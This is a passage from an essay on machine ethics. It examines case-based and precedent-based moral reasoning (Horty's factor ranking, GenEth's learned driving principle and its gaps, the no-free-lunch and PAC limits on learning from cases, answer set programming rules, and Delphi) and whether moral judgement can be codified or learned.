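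This is weaker evidence against keeping the cases than it seems, because Blass and Forbus also had the program compare each dilemma with every stored case in full, without a quick search first, and it was exactly as accurate as when it searched generalisations. The stored cases therefore contained what the program needed, but the quick search sometimes missed it because it went by superficial resemblance. Blass and Forbus point out that full comparison would be unworkable for something like a human memory, but a hospital with a few hundred recorded cases might manage it.

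The program rejected any analogy that contradicted its existing knowledge, and in this experiment it could only give the right answer or none. An accuracy of 75% would therefore mean that it gave no answer a quarter of the time. Hand-written rules had also determined in advance whether each choice broke a prohibition such as the one on killing, how many people it affected, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The program had to learn how these facts affected the verdict, but not which facts to consider. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and leave learning such facts to future work. Blass's later dissertation, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (2023), is about deriving rules from legal cases.

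### Decisions that rank reasons

An analogy only suggests an answer, whereas in common law an earlier decision can bind a later court. John Horty (2025), a philosopher at the University of Maryland, argues in *The Logic of Precedent* that a precedent binds later courts through the way it ranks reasons, not through a rule.

The model describes a case by its *factors*. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, defines factors as stereotyped patterns of fact that tend to favour one side. Guarini notes that they have much in common with contributory standards. A court decides for one side and gives some of that side's factors as its reason, and thereby ranks this reason above all the factors on the losing side.

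Suppose a court's reason for its decision is a set of factors U, and the factors favoring the losing side form the set V. Then any set that includes all of U outranks any subset of V. A later decision is allowed if it does not reverse a ranking from an earlier decision. If only one result is allowed, that result is *forced*; otherwise the case is *open*.

Suppose the nurses on a ward treat one another's decisions as precedents. When a patient refuses a drug, they recognise four factors. Two favour trying again to persuade him (he has misunderstood what the drug is; his life is in danger), and two favour accepting his refusal (staff have already asked him twice; he has a religious objection).

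| Patient | For trying again | For accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has confused a life-saving antibiotic with another drug | misunderstanding, danger | asked twice | precedent: try again, because of the misunderstanding |
| Has confused a vitamin pill with another drug | misunderstanding | asked twice | forced: try again |
| Has confused the antibiotic, and his religion forbids medication | misunderstanding, danger | asked twice, religious objection | open |

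The nurse in the antibiotic case ranked misunderstanding above having asked twice. In the vitamin pill case, the only possible reason to accept the refusal is that staff have asked twice. Accepting it would contradict the precedent by ranking that reason above misunderstanding, so staff must try again.

The patient with the religious objection is different because no earlier decision has ranked such an objection against anything. A nurse may accept his refusal on religious grounds, or she may try again because of the misunderstanding. The precedent still limits her reasons, since she may not accept his refusal merely because staff have asked twice. If she tries again because of the misunderstanding, she ranks it above both the religious objection and the fact that staff have asked twice, and her decision settles what to do with the next patient like him.

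Few people would want a nurse to ask a third time about a vitamin pill. The precedent's reason was too broad. If the nurse had given misunderstanding and danger together as her reason, she would have ranked only the combination of the two above having asked twice, and the precedent would not have settled the vitamin pill case.

Lawyers more often describe precedents as rules that later courts may narrow, as long as the narrowed rule still gives the same result in the original case. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty shows that this account is equivalent to his own, in which courts build up a shared ranking of reasons. He prefers his own partly because it explains why courts may narrow a rule only in this way.

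A more cautious version, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls the result model, does not use the reasons that courts give. A precedent then forces a result only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was. The Andersons call this inference common sense. If it were applied to the four patients of MedEthEx, it would leave open the two combinations that the program filled in by its own bias, and a person would have to decide them. Horty's own version relies on the same inference, so a holist would object to both versions.

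### Norms for a robot childminder

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that people could give machines norms in the same way, one decision at a time. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, calls the approach hybrid and describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Her example application is a robot childminder.

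Horty's book uses a family to illustrate how this could work. Jo and Jack respect each other's decisions about their children. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. Her decision ranks being at least nine above an unfinished dinner. The next day Max, who is twelve, has done his chores but has finished neither his dinner nor his homework. Jack sends him to bed because of the homework. Jo's decision allows this because Emma had finished her homework, but it would not have allowed Jack to refuse Max because of the unfinished dinner.

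Suppose a robot is looking after Emma one evening, and she has done her chores but hasn't finished her homework or her dinner. Jack ranked unfinished homework above being at least nine and having done one's chores, so the robot has to send her to bed. Neither parent has decided this about Emma or written a rule about television. If she had a cold, and a cold counted in favour of staying up but nobody had ranked it, the robot would have to ask.

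The parents did not have to agree on a principle first, or even discuss one. GenEth needs ethicists who agree on the verdicts, whereas here one person's decision is enough if it fits what others have already decided. Horty defends this method only as one sensible way, perhaps not the best, to combine people's different values into a shared ranking.

Horty's 2025 book extends the model to features that are present to some degree, which a program would need for scales like those of MedEthEx. He finds that this requires a more complicated ranking. According to the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, he is also working with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the computer scientist Cristinel Mateis on a project called AXAIS. It aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

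### Who lists the factors

Before the nurses in the example could rank factors, someone had to decide which four to recognise, and that choice partly determined the results. If "little is at stake" had been on the list as a factor for accepting a refusal, the nurse with the vitamin pill could have given it as her reason, and the case would have been open.

Horty's model handles this reasonably well, because the list of factors need not be complete at the start. When a nurse meets a patient who differs from earlier ones in some way that matters, she can add a factor and rank it without changing the earlier rankings. People therefore choose the factors gradually, as they deal with actual patients, which seems better than asking a committee to foresee every factor.

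But a long list of factors makes precedents less useful. With ten factors on each side, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. Suppose a decision rests on two factors and overrides three on the other side. That decision forces the same result in any case that has those two factors and no opposing factors beyond those three. The other eight factors on the winning side may be present or absent, so the decision covers 2⁸ × 2³ = 2,048 combinations, about one in 500. Real patients resemble one another much more than random combinations do, so a few hundred decisions might cover most of a ward's work. Still, a machine that uses many factors would often need help.

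If people can add factors freely, precedents may also stop constraining their decisions. Any two patients differ in some way, so a nurse who disliked a precedent could always find a difference and call it a factor. Someone has to judge whether the difference matters, just as the casuist had to judge which paradigm to use. The ranking makes this judgement visible because the nurse has to name the new factor, and others can challenge it.

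*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models to reason from cases without anyone first listing their factors. This would save a great deal of work, but it would also make it harder to say exactly which considerations a precedent had ranked above others.

### Precedents that clash or bind badly

The order of decisions matters too. If an open case could reasonably go either way, the first person to decide it settles it for everyone who comes later. A tired parent's decision binds the robot as firmly as a carefully considered one, and the formal model includes nothing to distinguish them.

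A later decision-maker can sometimes avoid following a precedent by pointing to a new factor. If the new case has the same factors as the old one, she has to *overrule* the precedent, which means reversing its ranking. Horty sees it as an advantage that his model sharply separates overruling from pointing out a difference. He also explores softer constraints, under which a precedent is persuasive but not absolute. The model does not specify who may overrule. In a legal system only certain courts may do so, and a family or a hospital would have to decide who has that authority over its machine.

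Courts have reasons to follow even a mediocre precedent. People make plans based on earlier decisions, and it seems unfair to treat similar litigants differently. Fairness also matters on a hospital ward, but a patient who refuses an antibiotic has rarely made plans based on what a nurse decided last month. If her decision was wrong, repeating it treats the next patient equally but makes the same mistake again. The case for binding precedent is therefore weaker on a ward than in law, and it is strongest where several people must share one machine and need to know what it will do.

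Real collections of decisions also tend to contain contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff in a new case and another requires a decision for the defendant. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) accepts that requiring consistency can be unrealistic, and describes an earlier solution that ranked the precedents and followed the preferred one in a conflict. Canavotto addresses the same problem in *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025). Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori use a logic of defeasible obligations in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (2025) to handle collections that are inconsistent or incomplete.

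A machine may be better than people at finding such conflicts. Guarini observes that people never consciously compare all their past judgements, and remove incoherence only between the few cases they are discussing. In Horty's model, a program can check a proposed decision against each stored precedent and report any that it contradicts before anyone acts on the decision. A nurse would then learn that a colleague had once decided the other way, and why, though she would still have to work out who was right.

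## The view that codification only moves into the choice of training cases

Horty's model leaves a case open when earlier decisions don't settle it. GenEth and Guarini's network return an answer for any case described in their terms, although people have judged only a few of those cases. Critics of learning from cases argue that these judgements alone can't determine the other answers, which also depend on the assumptions the learner uses to generalize from the judged cases to new ones. On this view, whoever picked the training cases and the learner has also settled the new cases, much as someone writing a rule would have, and perhaps without noticing.

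This view doesn't depend on particularism. Even if the generalists are right and a short, true principle exists for nurses or cars, the training cases might fit many other principles equally well, and then somebody's choices determine which one the machine learns.

### Three principles for the same six drivers

GenEth's principle for assisted driving shows how easily this happens. In plain words, one action is preferable to another if

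- it does better on staying in lane; or
- it does better on preventing collisions; or
- it does better on preventing harm to persons; or
- it does better on the speed limit and loses at most one point on harm; or
- it loses at most one point each on lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

Without the second line, the other four still fit all six training cases. The actions differed on collisions only in the case of the bale of hay, and the third line covers that case because taking control also did better on harm.

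A simple order of priority also fits the six cases: the preferred action is the one that prevents more harm to persons, with ties broken by collisions, then lane, then speed limit, then autonomy. Harm decides the cases of the hospital, the hay and the person ahead. Lane decides the case of the drifting driver, speed limit that of the driver speeding for no reason, and autonomy that of the driver who moved into a clear lane. This ordering is no more complicated than the published principle and can be written in GenEth's own form with five alternatives.

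Suppose a driver is about to scrape a bollard at walking pace. Nobody would be hurt, so taking control from the driver gains 2 on collisions, loses 2 on autonomy and changes nothing else.

| Principle | What to do about the bollard |
|---|---|
| GenEth's published principle | either action, since each is preferable to the other |
| The same without the line on collisions | leave the driver alone |
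| Order of priority | take control |

The published principle ends in a tie because taking control satisfies its second line, while leaving the driver alone satisfies its last line, which doesn't mention collisions. The ethicist probably didn't intend this, since Anderson and Anderson sum up their principle as requiring the system to avoid collisions, but the six verdicts don't rule it out. GenEth produced this principle rather than the order of priority because it raises its bounds no further than the cases require. The decision tree that the Andersons tried on the same cases uses a different method and produced a third rule.

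*Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, a short post from REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems, argues against the idea that morality is just what a huge set of moral examples has in common. The example of the drivers suggests one reason why that idea is mistaken. The six verdicts fit the published principle, its shortened version and the order of priority, so they don't determine which is right. More cases would rule out some of these rivals, but any finite set that omits some cases would leave others.

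### Why every learner needs a bias

The *no free lunch* theorems, a family of mathematical results that David Wolpert and others published from the 1990s on, show that no learner is neutral enough to draw its conclusions from the cases alone. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts sun or rain on each of three days. There are eight possible histories of the three days. Any forecasting method gets every day right in exactly one history, makes one mistake in three, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets every day wrong in the remaining one.

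The method "predict sun on the first day, and after that the same weather as the day before" is perfect if all three days are sunny and always wrong if the weather is rainy, sunny, rainy. A method that always makes the opposite prediction is always wrong in the first case and perfect in the second. Averaged over all eight possible histories, each method is right half the time, and so is tossing a coin. A method can do better only if some histories are more likely than others and it happens to favour those.

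The same reasoning applies to the car. After six cases, GenEth's scales allow nine values for the differentials on collisions, speed limit and harm, and five for those on lane and autonomy, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 possible differentials. Apart from the one in which the two actions are equal in every respect, these form 9,112 mirror-image pairs. The ethicist judged six pairs, which leaves 2^9,106 ways to rank the rest. For any unjudged pair, each action is preferred in exactly half of these ways. A learner that treated them all as equally likely would therefore learn nothing from the six verdicts about a seventh case.

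This is less worrying than it sounds, because nobody believes that all those rankings are equally likely. Most of them are absurd, for example because they approve of preventing slight harm but not severe harm in otherwise identical circumstances. Stenseke accepts that we can justify a particular learner relative to assumptions about its domain, even if no learner suits every domain.

Leslie Valiant's theory of *probably approximately correct* learning puts a number on how much such assumptions help. Suppose the learner considers a finite set of H possible rules, one of which is right. To find a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, with a risk of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

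n = (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

randomly drawn training cases. One of GenEth's alternatives consists of five lower bounds, which one can choose in 18,225 ways, so there are at most 18,225⁵ principles with five alternatives. If we allow 10% errors and a 5% risk of failure, about 520 cases are enough. A learner that considered every possible ranking of the 9,112 pairs would need about 63,000 cases by the same formula, or seven times as many as there are pairs. It would be quicker to judge them all.

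The result therefore depends heavily on the restriction to short principles, which helps only if a short principle of this form is correct. The formula also assumes that the training cases are a random sample of the situations in which the machine will later be used. GenEth's ethicist picked six by hand, so the formula's guarantee does not apply. Her six cases may still be better than six random ones, because an ethicist can choose drivers who raise different issues, but that depends on her thinking of the right ones.

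A weather forecaster's assumptions are tested every day, because the forecasts visibly fail if the weather stops behaving as it used to. Assumptions about ethics can be tested only against further moral judgements. Stenseke therefore argues that moral machine learning presupposes answers to the questions it is meant to answer, and doubts that such systems can produce genuinely new moral insight.

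The doubt seems to go too far. People can learn something new from verdicts they already accept and assumptions they already share, as a mathematician can from familiar axioms. If the Andersons are right that nobody had stated their principle about refused treatments before, the ethicists got a principle from the program that they had not explicitly given it.

### Does the anti-codifiability argument reach learning machines?

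Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend a much more ambitious claim, which they direct at autonomous weapons. Many objections to these weapons concern defects that engineers might one day fix, such as poor targeting. Purves and colleagues want an objection that would survive any improvement. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs it as follows:

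1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as McDowell and Dancy. They leave open what moral judgement requires instead of a code. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions to each other, but they hold that a programmed robot could have none of these. They spend little time on the first premise. Philosophical Disquisitions objects to it on the grounds that a programmer who uses machine learning writes rules of induction, not moral rules, and the machine infers its own principles from a large set of sample cases.

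Whether this reply works depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that somebody can state moral judgement as a list of principles, McDowell and Dancy give reasons to doubt that moral judgement is codifiable, but the first premise is false of learning machines, because nobody has to state such a list to train a network. This is why Dancy could appeal to networks himself. If it means that some finite procedure, however long and unreadable, gives the right verdicts, the first premise is true of every computer. The second premise then needs an argument that nobody could ever build a network that judges as well as a competent person, and the fact that written codes always meet exceptions doesn't establish that.

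Purves and colleagues also cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of discrete instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. This comes closer to supporting their claim about all future machines. But language models have since learned a great deal that nobody wrote down as instructions, so Dreyfus's argument is now a weak basis for that claim.

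Their other objection doesn't depend on codifiability. They concede that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a soldier, but they argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions tests this objection by comparing a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier. In any case, the choice of training cases doesn't affect this objection.

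So the argument doesn't apply to learning machines as it stands, although a more modest version does. A machine that lacks the background McDowell's pupil shares with his teacher could get every training case right and then judge new cases differently. Purves and colleagues want a claim that holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", but the modest version holds only for machines whose inductive bias differs from ours in ways that matter, and we would have to find out which machines those are.

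### Why more data might not help

Critics argue that a shortage of data isn't the reason systems learn the wrong rules. They therefore doubt that training on more cases will remove those rules, even with the hundreds of thousands of moral judgements that language models have learned from.

A program that looks for cancer in medical images also learns from labels that people supply, but a pathologist can check those labels by examining the tissue. Someone can therefore, in principle, discover an error that the program and the labels share. Moral verdicts have no comparable independent check. Asking more people or reflecting longer is worthwhile, but it yields more verdicts of the same kind. If the people who supply the labels all overlook the same consideration, a machine trained on a million of their labels would reliably overlook it too.

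Developers filter the judgements they use for training because raw judgements contain prejudices. To do this, they need some idea of which judgements are prejudiced, which they may take from a theory of justice or from their own intuitions. Either way, a standard that nobody learned from the cases decides which cases the machine may learn from. If the developers wrote that standard down, it would look much like the rules they had hoped to avoid writing.

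The common practice of discarding cases that people disagree about makes the underdetermination worse. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, they had workers label one another's scenarios and discarded those with low agreement. The Andersons similarly train GenEth only on cases where ethicists agree. Discarding contested cases is sensible if the aim is clean labels, but people tend to agree on a case when every plausible principle gives the same answer. The contested cases are the ones that would distinguish rival principles, so adding a thousand more uncontested cases may do little to narrow the choice between them.

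This argument is strongest against adding more cases of the same kind, and it doesn't show that better-chosen cases would fail. Some cases are easy to judge and still distinguish between the rival principles, and one of them exposes a serious gap in GenEth's driving principle.

### A driver leaves his lane to avoid a pedestrian

A pedestrian steps into the road, and the driver swerves out of his lane to avoid her. Hardly anyone would think the automatic system should take control, because it would keep the car in its lane and hit her.

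On the Andersons' scales, leaving the driver alone scores −1 on staying in lane and 1 each on autonomy and preventing harm, while taking control has the opposite scores. The actions are equal on the speed limit. They are also equal on preventing collisions, which the Andersons use for damage to vehicles. (In their own case of a person in front of the car, both actions score 0 on it.)

| Comparison | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm | Line that applies |
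|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone over take control | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | does better on harm |
| Take control over leave alone | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | does better on lane |

Each action comes out as preferable to the other. In the Andersons' scheme this makes them equally good, so the system may take either one, including hitting the pedestrian.

The principle goes wrong because no training case has a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding harm. The hospital case has a conflict between the speed limit and avoiding harm, so the line on the speed limit includes a condition about harm. The drifting driver had nothing ahead of him, so the line on lanes has no such condition. A human author who wrote "keep the car in its lane" could have forgotten the same exception, though here the omission was in the list of cases instead of in a rule.

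This example is one of many. The published principle makes each action preferable to the other for 12,995 of the 18,225 possible differentials, or 71%. It ranks the actions in just one direction for the remaining 5,230. The Andersons don't give these figures, but we can calculate them by checking the principle against each differential.

A more cautious learner could treat the six verdicts as the result model treats precedents, and decide a new case only if one action is at least as strong on every duty as the better action was in a judged case. This learner settles 3,290 differentials. GenEth gives the same answer on all of these, and its other 1,940 one-way rankings come from its bias. Where the cautious learner has no verdict, it can refer the case to a person, while GenEth's principle ranks the two actions as equally good, a difference that matters when there is a pedestrian in the road.

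These counts give every combination of scores the same weight, however unrealistic it is. For example, taking control always overrides the driver in the six cases, so the actions always differ by 2 on autonomy, but the count includes thousands of combinations in which they differ by less or not at all. Without those, 5,150 of the remaining 7,290 differentials are ties, which is again 71%. But some combinations occur on real roads every day and others never do. The figures therefore measure how much of the space of cases the six verdicts determine, not how often an actual car would face a case they leave undecided.

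### A seventh case

The Andersons have a good answer to the pedestrian, which is to enter her as a seventh case. The ethicist states that leaving the driver alone is preferable, and the mirror image (0, 2, −2, 0, −2) becomes a negative example. It differs from the drifting driver's case, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), only in the last number. Any alternative that covers the drifting driver must therefore exclude the new negative example by a lower bound on harm, and a bound of −1 is the lowest that will do it. The smallest repair changes the first line to

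- Δ staying in lane ≥ 1 and Δ prevention of harm ≥ −1.

Taking control no longer satisfies any line, and the system lets the driver swerve.

The repair affects many cases besides the pedestrian's, raising the number of differentials that the principle ranks in only one direction from 5,230 to 7,930. The cautious learner would gain only 300 from the same verdict, so most of the improvement comes from GenEth's tendency to generalise. That bias seems helpful here, because in all 2,700 newly ranked differentials an action had won on lane despite being at least two points worse for somebody's safety.

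It still leaves some ties. If the driver swerves to spare the pedestrian a smaller harm, the actions differ by only one point and still tie. The line on collisions also has the fault that the line on lanes had. If a driver steers into a parked car to avoid a child, taking control might save the parked car and hit the child, and the principle would again allow either action. An eighth case could add the same condition about harm to that line. Together, the two easy verdicts would then have raised the one-way rankings from a minority to 13,330, or 73% of the total.

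This counts against the pessimistic reading of the critics' view. Someone could find these gaps by looking at the principle and asking what it would do about a pedestrian, without agreement on a theory or a million labels.

### Provisional verdicts

The Andersons call the principle's implications for untested cases "provisional determinations", and they expect further cases to refine the principle. On this reading, the pedestrian case is a normal step in using GenEth rather than a refutation of it.

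That is fair while an ethicist is using the program at a desk. It is less reassuring once the principle is in a car, because the car has to act on a provisional verdict exactly as it would on a final one, and the principle does not distinguish the two. The designers could keep the distinction by having the car check whether a situation is at least as clear as one that somebody has judged, and take a safe default action if it is not. With only six cases, the car would have to take the default action most of the time.

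GenEth's help system already suggests further cases to enter. A program could also list every combination for which both actions come out as preferable, as the counts above required. This search would have found the conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm without anyone having to imagine a pedestrian. The ethicist would still have to think of a realistic situation that fits the numbers and judge it. The search would also miss wrong verdicts that favor only one action, because it looks only for combinations where both come out as preferable, and it could only combine features already on the list.

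### Is judging easier than writing?

The most important reply accepts that the work of codification moves into the choice of training cases, but holds that this is an improvement. People who could never write an adequate rule for nurses can often say at once what a nurse should do for a particular patient. The members of the commission on research ethics agreed about experiments while disagreeing about principles. Even McDowell's argument against codes relies on our ability to judge cases without a code, since he says that applying any code mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong.

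If judging cases is easier than writing principles, then a method that asks people only for judgements has an advantage, even if much of the work now lies in choosing the cases. The pedestrian case supports this. Both methods require someone to notice the gap in the principle, but with GenEth they then only have to describe the case and give the verdict "leave him alone", whereas to repair the principle by hand they would have to find the faulty line and work out a condition that keeps the other verdicts correct.

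Two of the tasks remain, however. Noticing the gap is as hard as before, and is where rule-writers usually fail. Describing the case requires numbers, and "the harm differs by 2" is a much harder judgement than "leave him alone". An ethicist who is confident about the verdict may have no firm opinion about the score. Yet the score matters as much as the verdict, because with a difference of 1 the repaired principle would still allow the car to take control.

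How much this matters depends on the size of the domain. MedEthEx had only 18 combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy. An ethicist could judge all of them in an afternoon, and then neither the choice of cases nor the program's bias would affect the verdict on any case described by those scales. The driving dilemma has 9,112 pairs with just five duties, and adding a sixth with nine values would multiply the number of possible differentials by nine. In a domain that large, someone has to choose a few cases to judge, and the verdicts on the rest will depend partly on that choice.

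## Whether the relevant features can be learned or must be listed

Even if an ethicist judged all 18 of MedEthEx's combinations, those judgments would cover only what its three scales record. Suppose the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds has an infection that he could pass on to his children. Accepting his refusal already gets the worst possible score for harm, so the danger to the children doesn't change the score, and the program still recommends accepting it. For the program to take the children into account, somebody has to add a feature or a finer scale.

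In GenEth, the ethicist decides what to record about a situation, with some help from the program. Other researchers have tried to automate more of this work, in some cases with language models that take ordinary sentences as input.

### Two speeding drivers

GenEth helps when two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts. Anderson and Anderson argue that if both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a way the scores leave out, so the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale.

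Suppose she had described the two speeding drivers only by respect for autonomy and keeping within the speed limit, each scored as 1 or −1. The system should leave the driver on his way to the hospital alone, which scores 2 higher on autonomy and 2 lower on the speed limit than taking control, or (2, −2). It should take control from the driver with no apparent reason to speed, which gives (−2, 2). But taking control from the first driver, which would be wrong, also gives (−2, 2), so the principle would have to be both true and false of the same numbers.

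| Description | To hospital: leave alone | No reason: take control | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, speed limit | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| The same, with harm added | (2, −2, 2) | (−2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| The same, with a finer scale for speeding | (2, −2) | (−2, 4) | (0, 2) |

Either repair removes the contradiction, but they lead to different principles. A third driver might greatly exceed the limit to reach a hospital, and a fourth might exceed it slightly for no reason. If the ethicist adds only harm, the third driver gets the same numbers as the first and the fourth gets the same numbers as the second, so the system leaves the third alone and takes control from the fourth. If she adds only the finer scale, the third driver matches the second and the fourth matches the first, which reverses both answers. No learning algorithm could change this, because each new driver has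 the same numbers as one she has already judged. The published cases include both repairs, and the published principle gives these two drivers the same answers as adding only harm does.

The ethicist can therefore tell from the contradiction that something is missing, but she has to know what it is. She also gets no warning until she enters two cases that clash. The patient with the infection would contradict the original antibiotic case only after somebody thought of him and entered his case with the verdict "try again".

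GenEth also depends on her, more than its rule for inferring duties suggests, to decide whether each feature should be maximised or minimised. Under that rule, the program infers a duty to minimise any feature that is absent from the preferable action. When a driver keeps drifting out of his lane, the preferable action is to take control, and respect for his autonomy is absent from that action. If this were the first case and the program applied the rule literally, it would infer a duty to minimise respect for autonomy. Anderson and Anderson avoid this by choosing duties to maximise every feature in the example because these "seem most appropriate". That choice is surely right, but making it requires someone who already knows that autonomy is good and was outweighed in this case.

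The explicit list has a clear advantage when ethicists disagree. They can check whether they named different features, gave the same feature different degrees, or agreed on the description but weighed the features differently. If each gave only a verdict, the source of their disagreement would be hard to find.

### When more of a good thing makes an action worse

Because a GenEth principle sets only lower bounds, doing better on a duty can never count against an action. The principle can therefore fit two verdicts only if their differentials add up to more than zero on at least one duty. The last column of the table shows whether this condition holds. The same condition applies to a single case, since the preferable action has to do better on at least one duty.

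A feature that changes direction can fail even this test. For example, a nurse ought to tell a patient her diagnosis unless the patient has asked not to know. If telling scores 1 and silence scores −1, the differential is 2 when the patient has not asked and −2 when she has. No lower bound can fit the second verdict, because silence, the preferable action, does worse on the only duty in the description.

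Adding "she has asked not to know" as a feature does not help. She has made this request whichever action the nurse takes, so both actions get the same score on that feature and the differential is 0. Every background fact that is the same for both actions cancels out in this way. Many of Dancy's enabling conditions, such as whether somebody forced me to make a promise, are facts of this kind.

The ethicist can split the feature instead. "Telling a patient who has asked not to know" gets a duty to minimise, and "telling any other patient" gets a duty to maximise. The two cases are then (0, 2) and (2, 0), and a principle can easily fit both. (She could also keep telling as a good and add respect for the patient's request, which would always outweigh it. The verdicts would be the same, although a holist would deny that telling still counts in its own favour.)

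So holism does not prevent GenEth from fitting the verdicts. But if the ethicist may split features whenever she likes, the program can fit anything. In the extreme, every case gets its own feature and the program learns nothing about the next one. Even after a single split, the program can no longer use what the ethicist has said about wanted disclosures to judge unwanted ones.

Somebody also has to apply the split to new patients. A nurse can find out whether a patient has asked not to know, but sorting enjoyment into innocent and malicious is much harder, and the holist can reply that doing so already requires the competence that the principle was supposed to capture. If ten yes-or-no conditions could each affect the direction of a feature, there would be 1,024 combinations to sort into two groups. A short definition might sort them correctly if the conditions work in a regular way, but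 holists doubt that they always do.

GenEth could provide some evidence on this. If holists are right, an ethicist who keeps entering cases should have to keep splitting and adding features, but if generalists are right, the list should eventually stop growing. In the driving example, the first case introduced three features and the third added two more. The last three cases needed only wider scales for the existing features. This fits the generalist prediction, but six hand-picked cases are far too few to test it.

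### Learning exceptions from customer service

In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2. They wrongly suppose that the Andersons' programs add up weighted scores, but their doubt about the numbers is reasonable. Their own program uses no such grades. It learns from customer service exchanges that someone has judged ethical or unethical, because company codes that require honesty or confidentiality rarely specify what these mean in a particular conversation.

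The program represents an exchange as logical facts and uses ILP to learn rules in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming that allows for exceptions. A rule can include a condition such as "not relevant", which holds unless the program can derive that the answer is relevant. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) justifies the choice of answer set programming on the grounds that ethical rules are defaults, which hold in general but have exceptions.

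In the main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. The trainer judges this unethical. From this and four other judged answers, the program learned the rule

- unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).

Under this rule, an answer V is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is not relevant. From another exchange, the program learned that it is unethical to pass on damaging information about a competitor, which the trainer had judged unethical even if the information is true. The other company's being a competitor is a background fact, which would cancel out in GenEth but can be a condition here. This format is therefore better suited to features that count for an action in some cases and against it in others.

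However, the program was given these conditions rather than finding them in the conversation. Its input already contained the facts that "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan and is irrelevant. The other four answers had placeholder names such as "xxx" instead of wording, again with their properties attached. A list of permitted conditions restricted the rule to whether an answer is sensitive and whether it is relevant, so the program only had to work out how to combine the two.

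Even that was less of an achievement than it seems, because a shorter rule, "sensitive slogans are unethical", fits the five answers equally well. All three unethical answers were both sensitive and irrelevant, and the two acceptable ones were neither. The shorter rule would forbid an honest reply to a customer who had asked about the environment. The learning method is supposed to prefer rules with fewer conditions, but Dyoub and colleagues do not explain why it returned the longer one.

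Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use a different learning program that revises its rules case by case. In the first exchange, the answer claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. Since this answer is unethical, the program starts with the rule that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, it narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. After two more exchanges, it has two rules, one against claims without evidence and one against spreading false beliefs.

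In Dyoub and colleagues' system, the trainer types in the requests and responses as ordinary sentences. The first step is to turn these sentences into logical facts, for which they refer to other work. One of the sentences is "Without our product you become fat", and its accompanying facts are that it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. Whoever or whatever produces those facts has already made most of the moral judgments before the learning starts.

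Dyoub and colleagues (2020) suggest that ethicists should approve the rules a program generates. This is a sensible safeguard, and readable rules make it possible. But an ethicist who approves the rule about slogans has not seen how the system will decide which slogans are sensitive, and two systems with the same approved rule could treat the same reply differently.

### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present Delphi, a system that judges cases without a list of features or human scores for harm or autonomy. It takes a short text such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and returns a verdict such as "it's bad". To build it, they took a language model with 11 billion weights that already had some training in common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers.

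In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels for 92.8% of the examples held back from training. GPT-3 reached 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with a few, while GPT-4 reached 79.5% without examples. The older GPT-3 did better with a few examples than GPT-4 did with none, which suggests that some of Delphi's lead came from familiarity with this kind of question and label. All these models are now several generations old, so the comparison is little evidence of what current ones could do without special training.

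Delphi adjusts its verdicts to context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rates mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. In a set of 259 situations with varying amounts of context, adding context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. When Jiang and colleagues also counted how far it moved, agreement was 74.5%. Nobody had to enter "neighbours within earshot" as a feature, so a learner can evidently pick up many conditions that an ethicist would never get round to listing.

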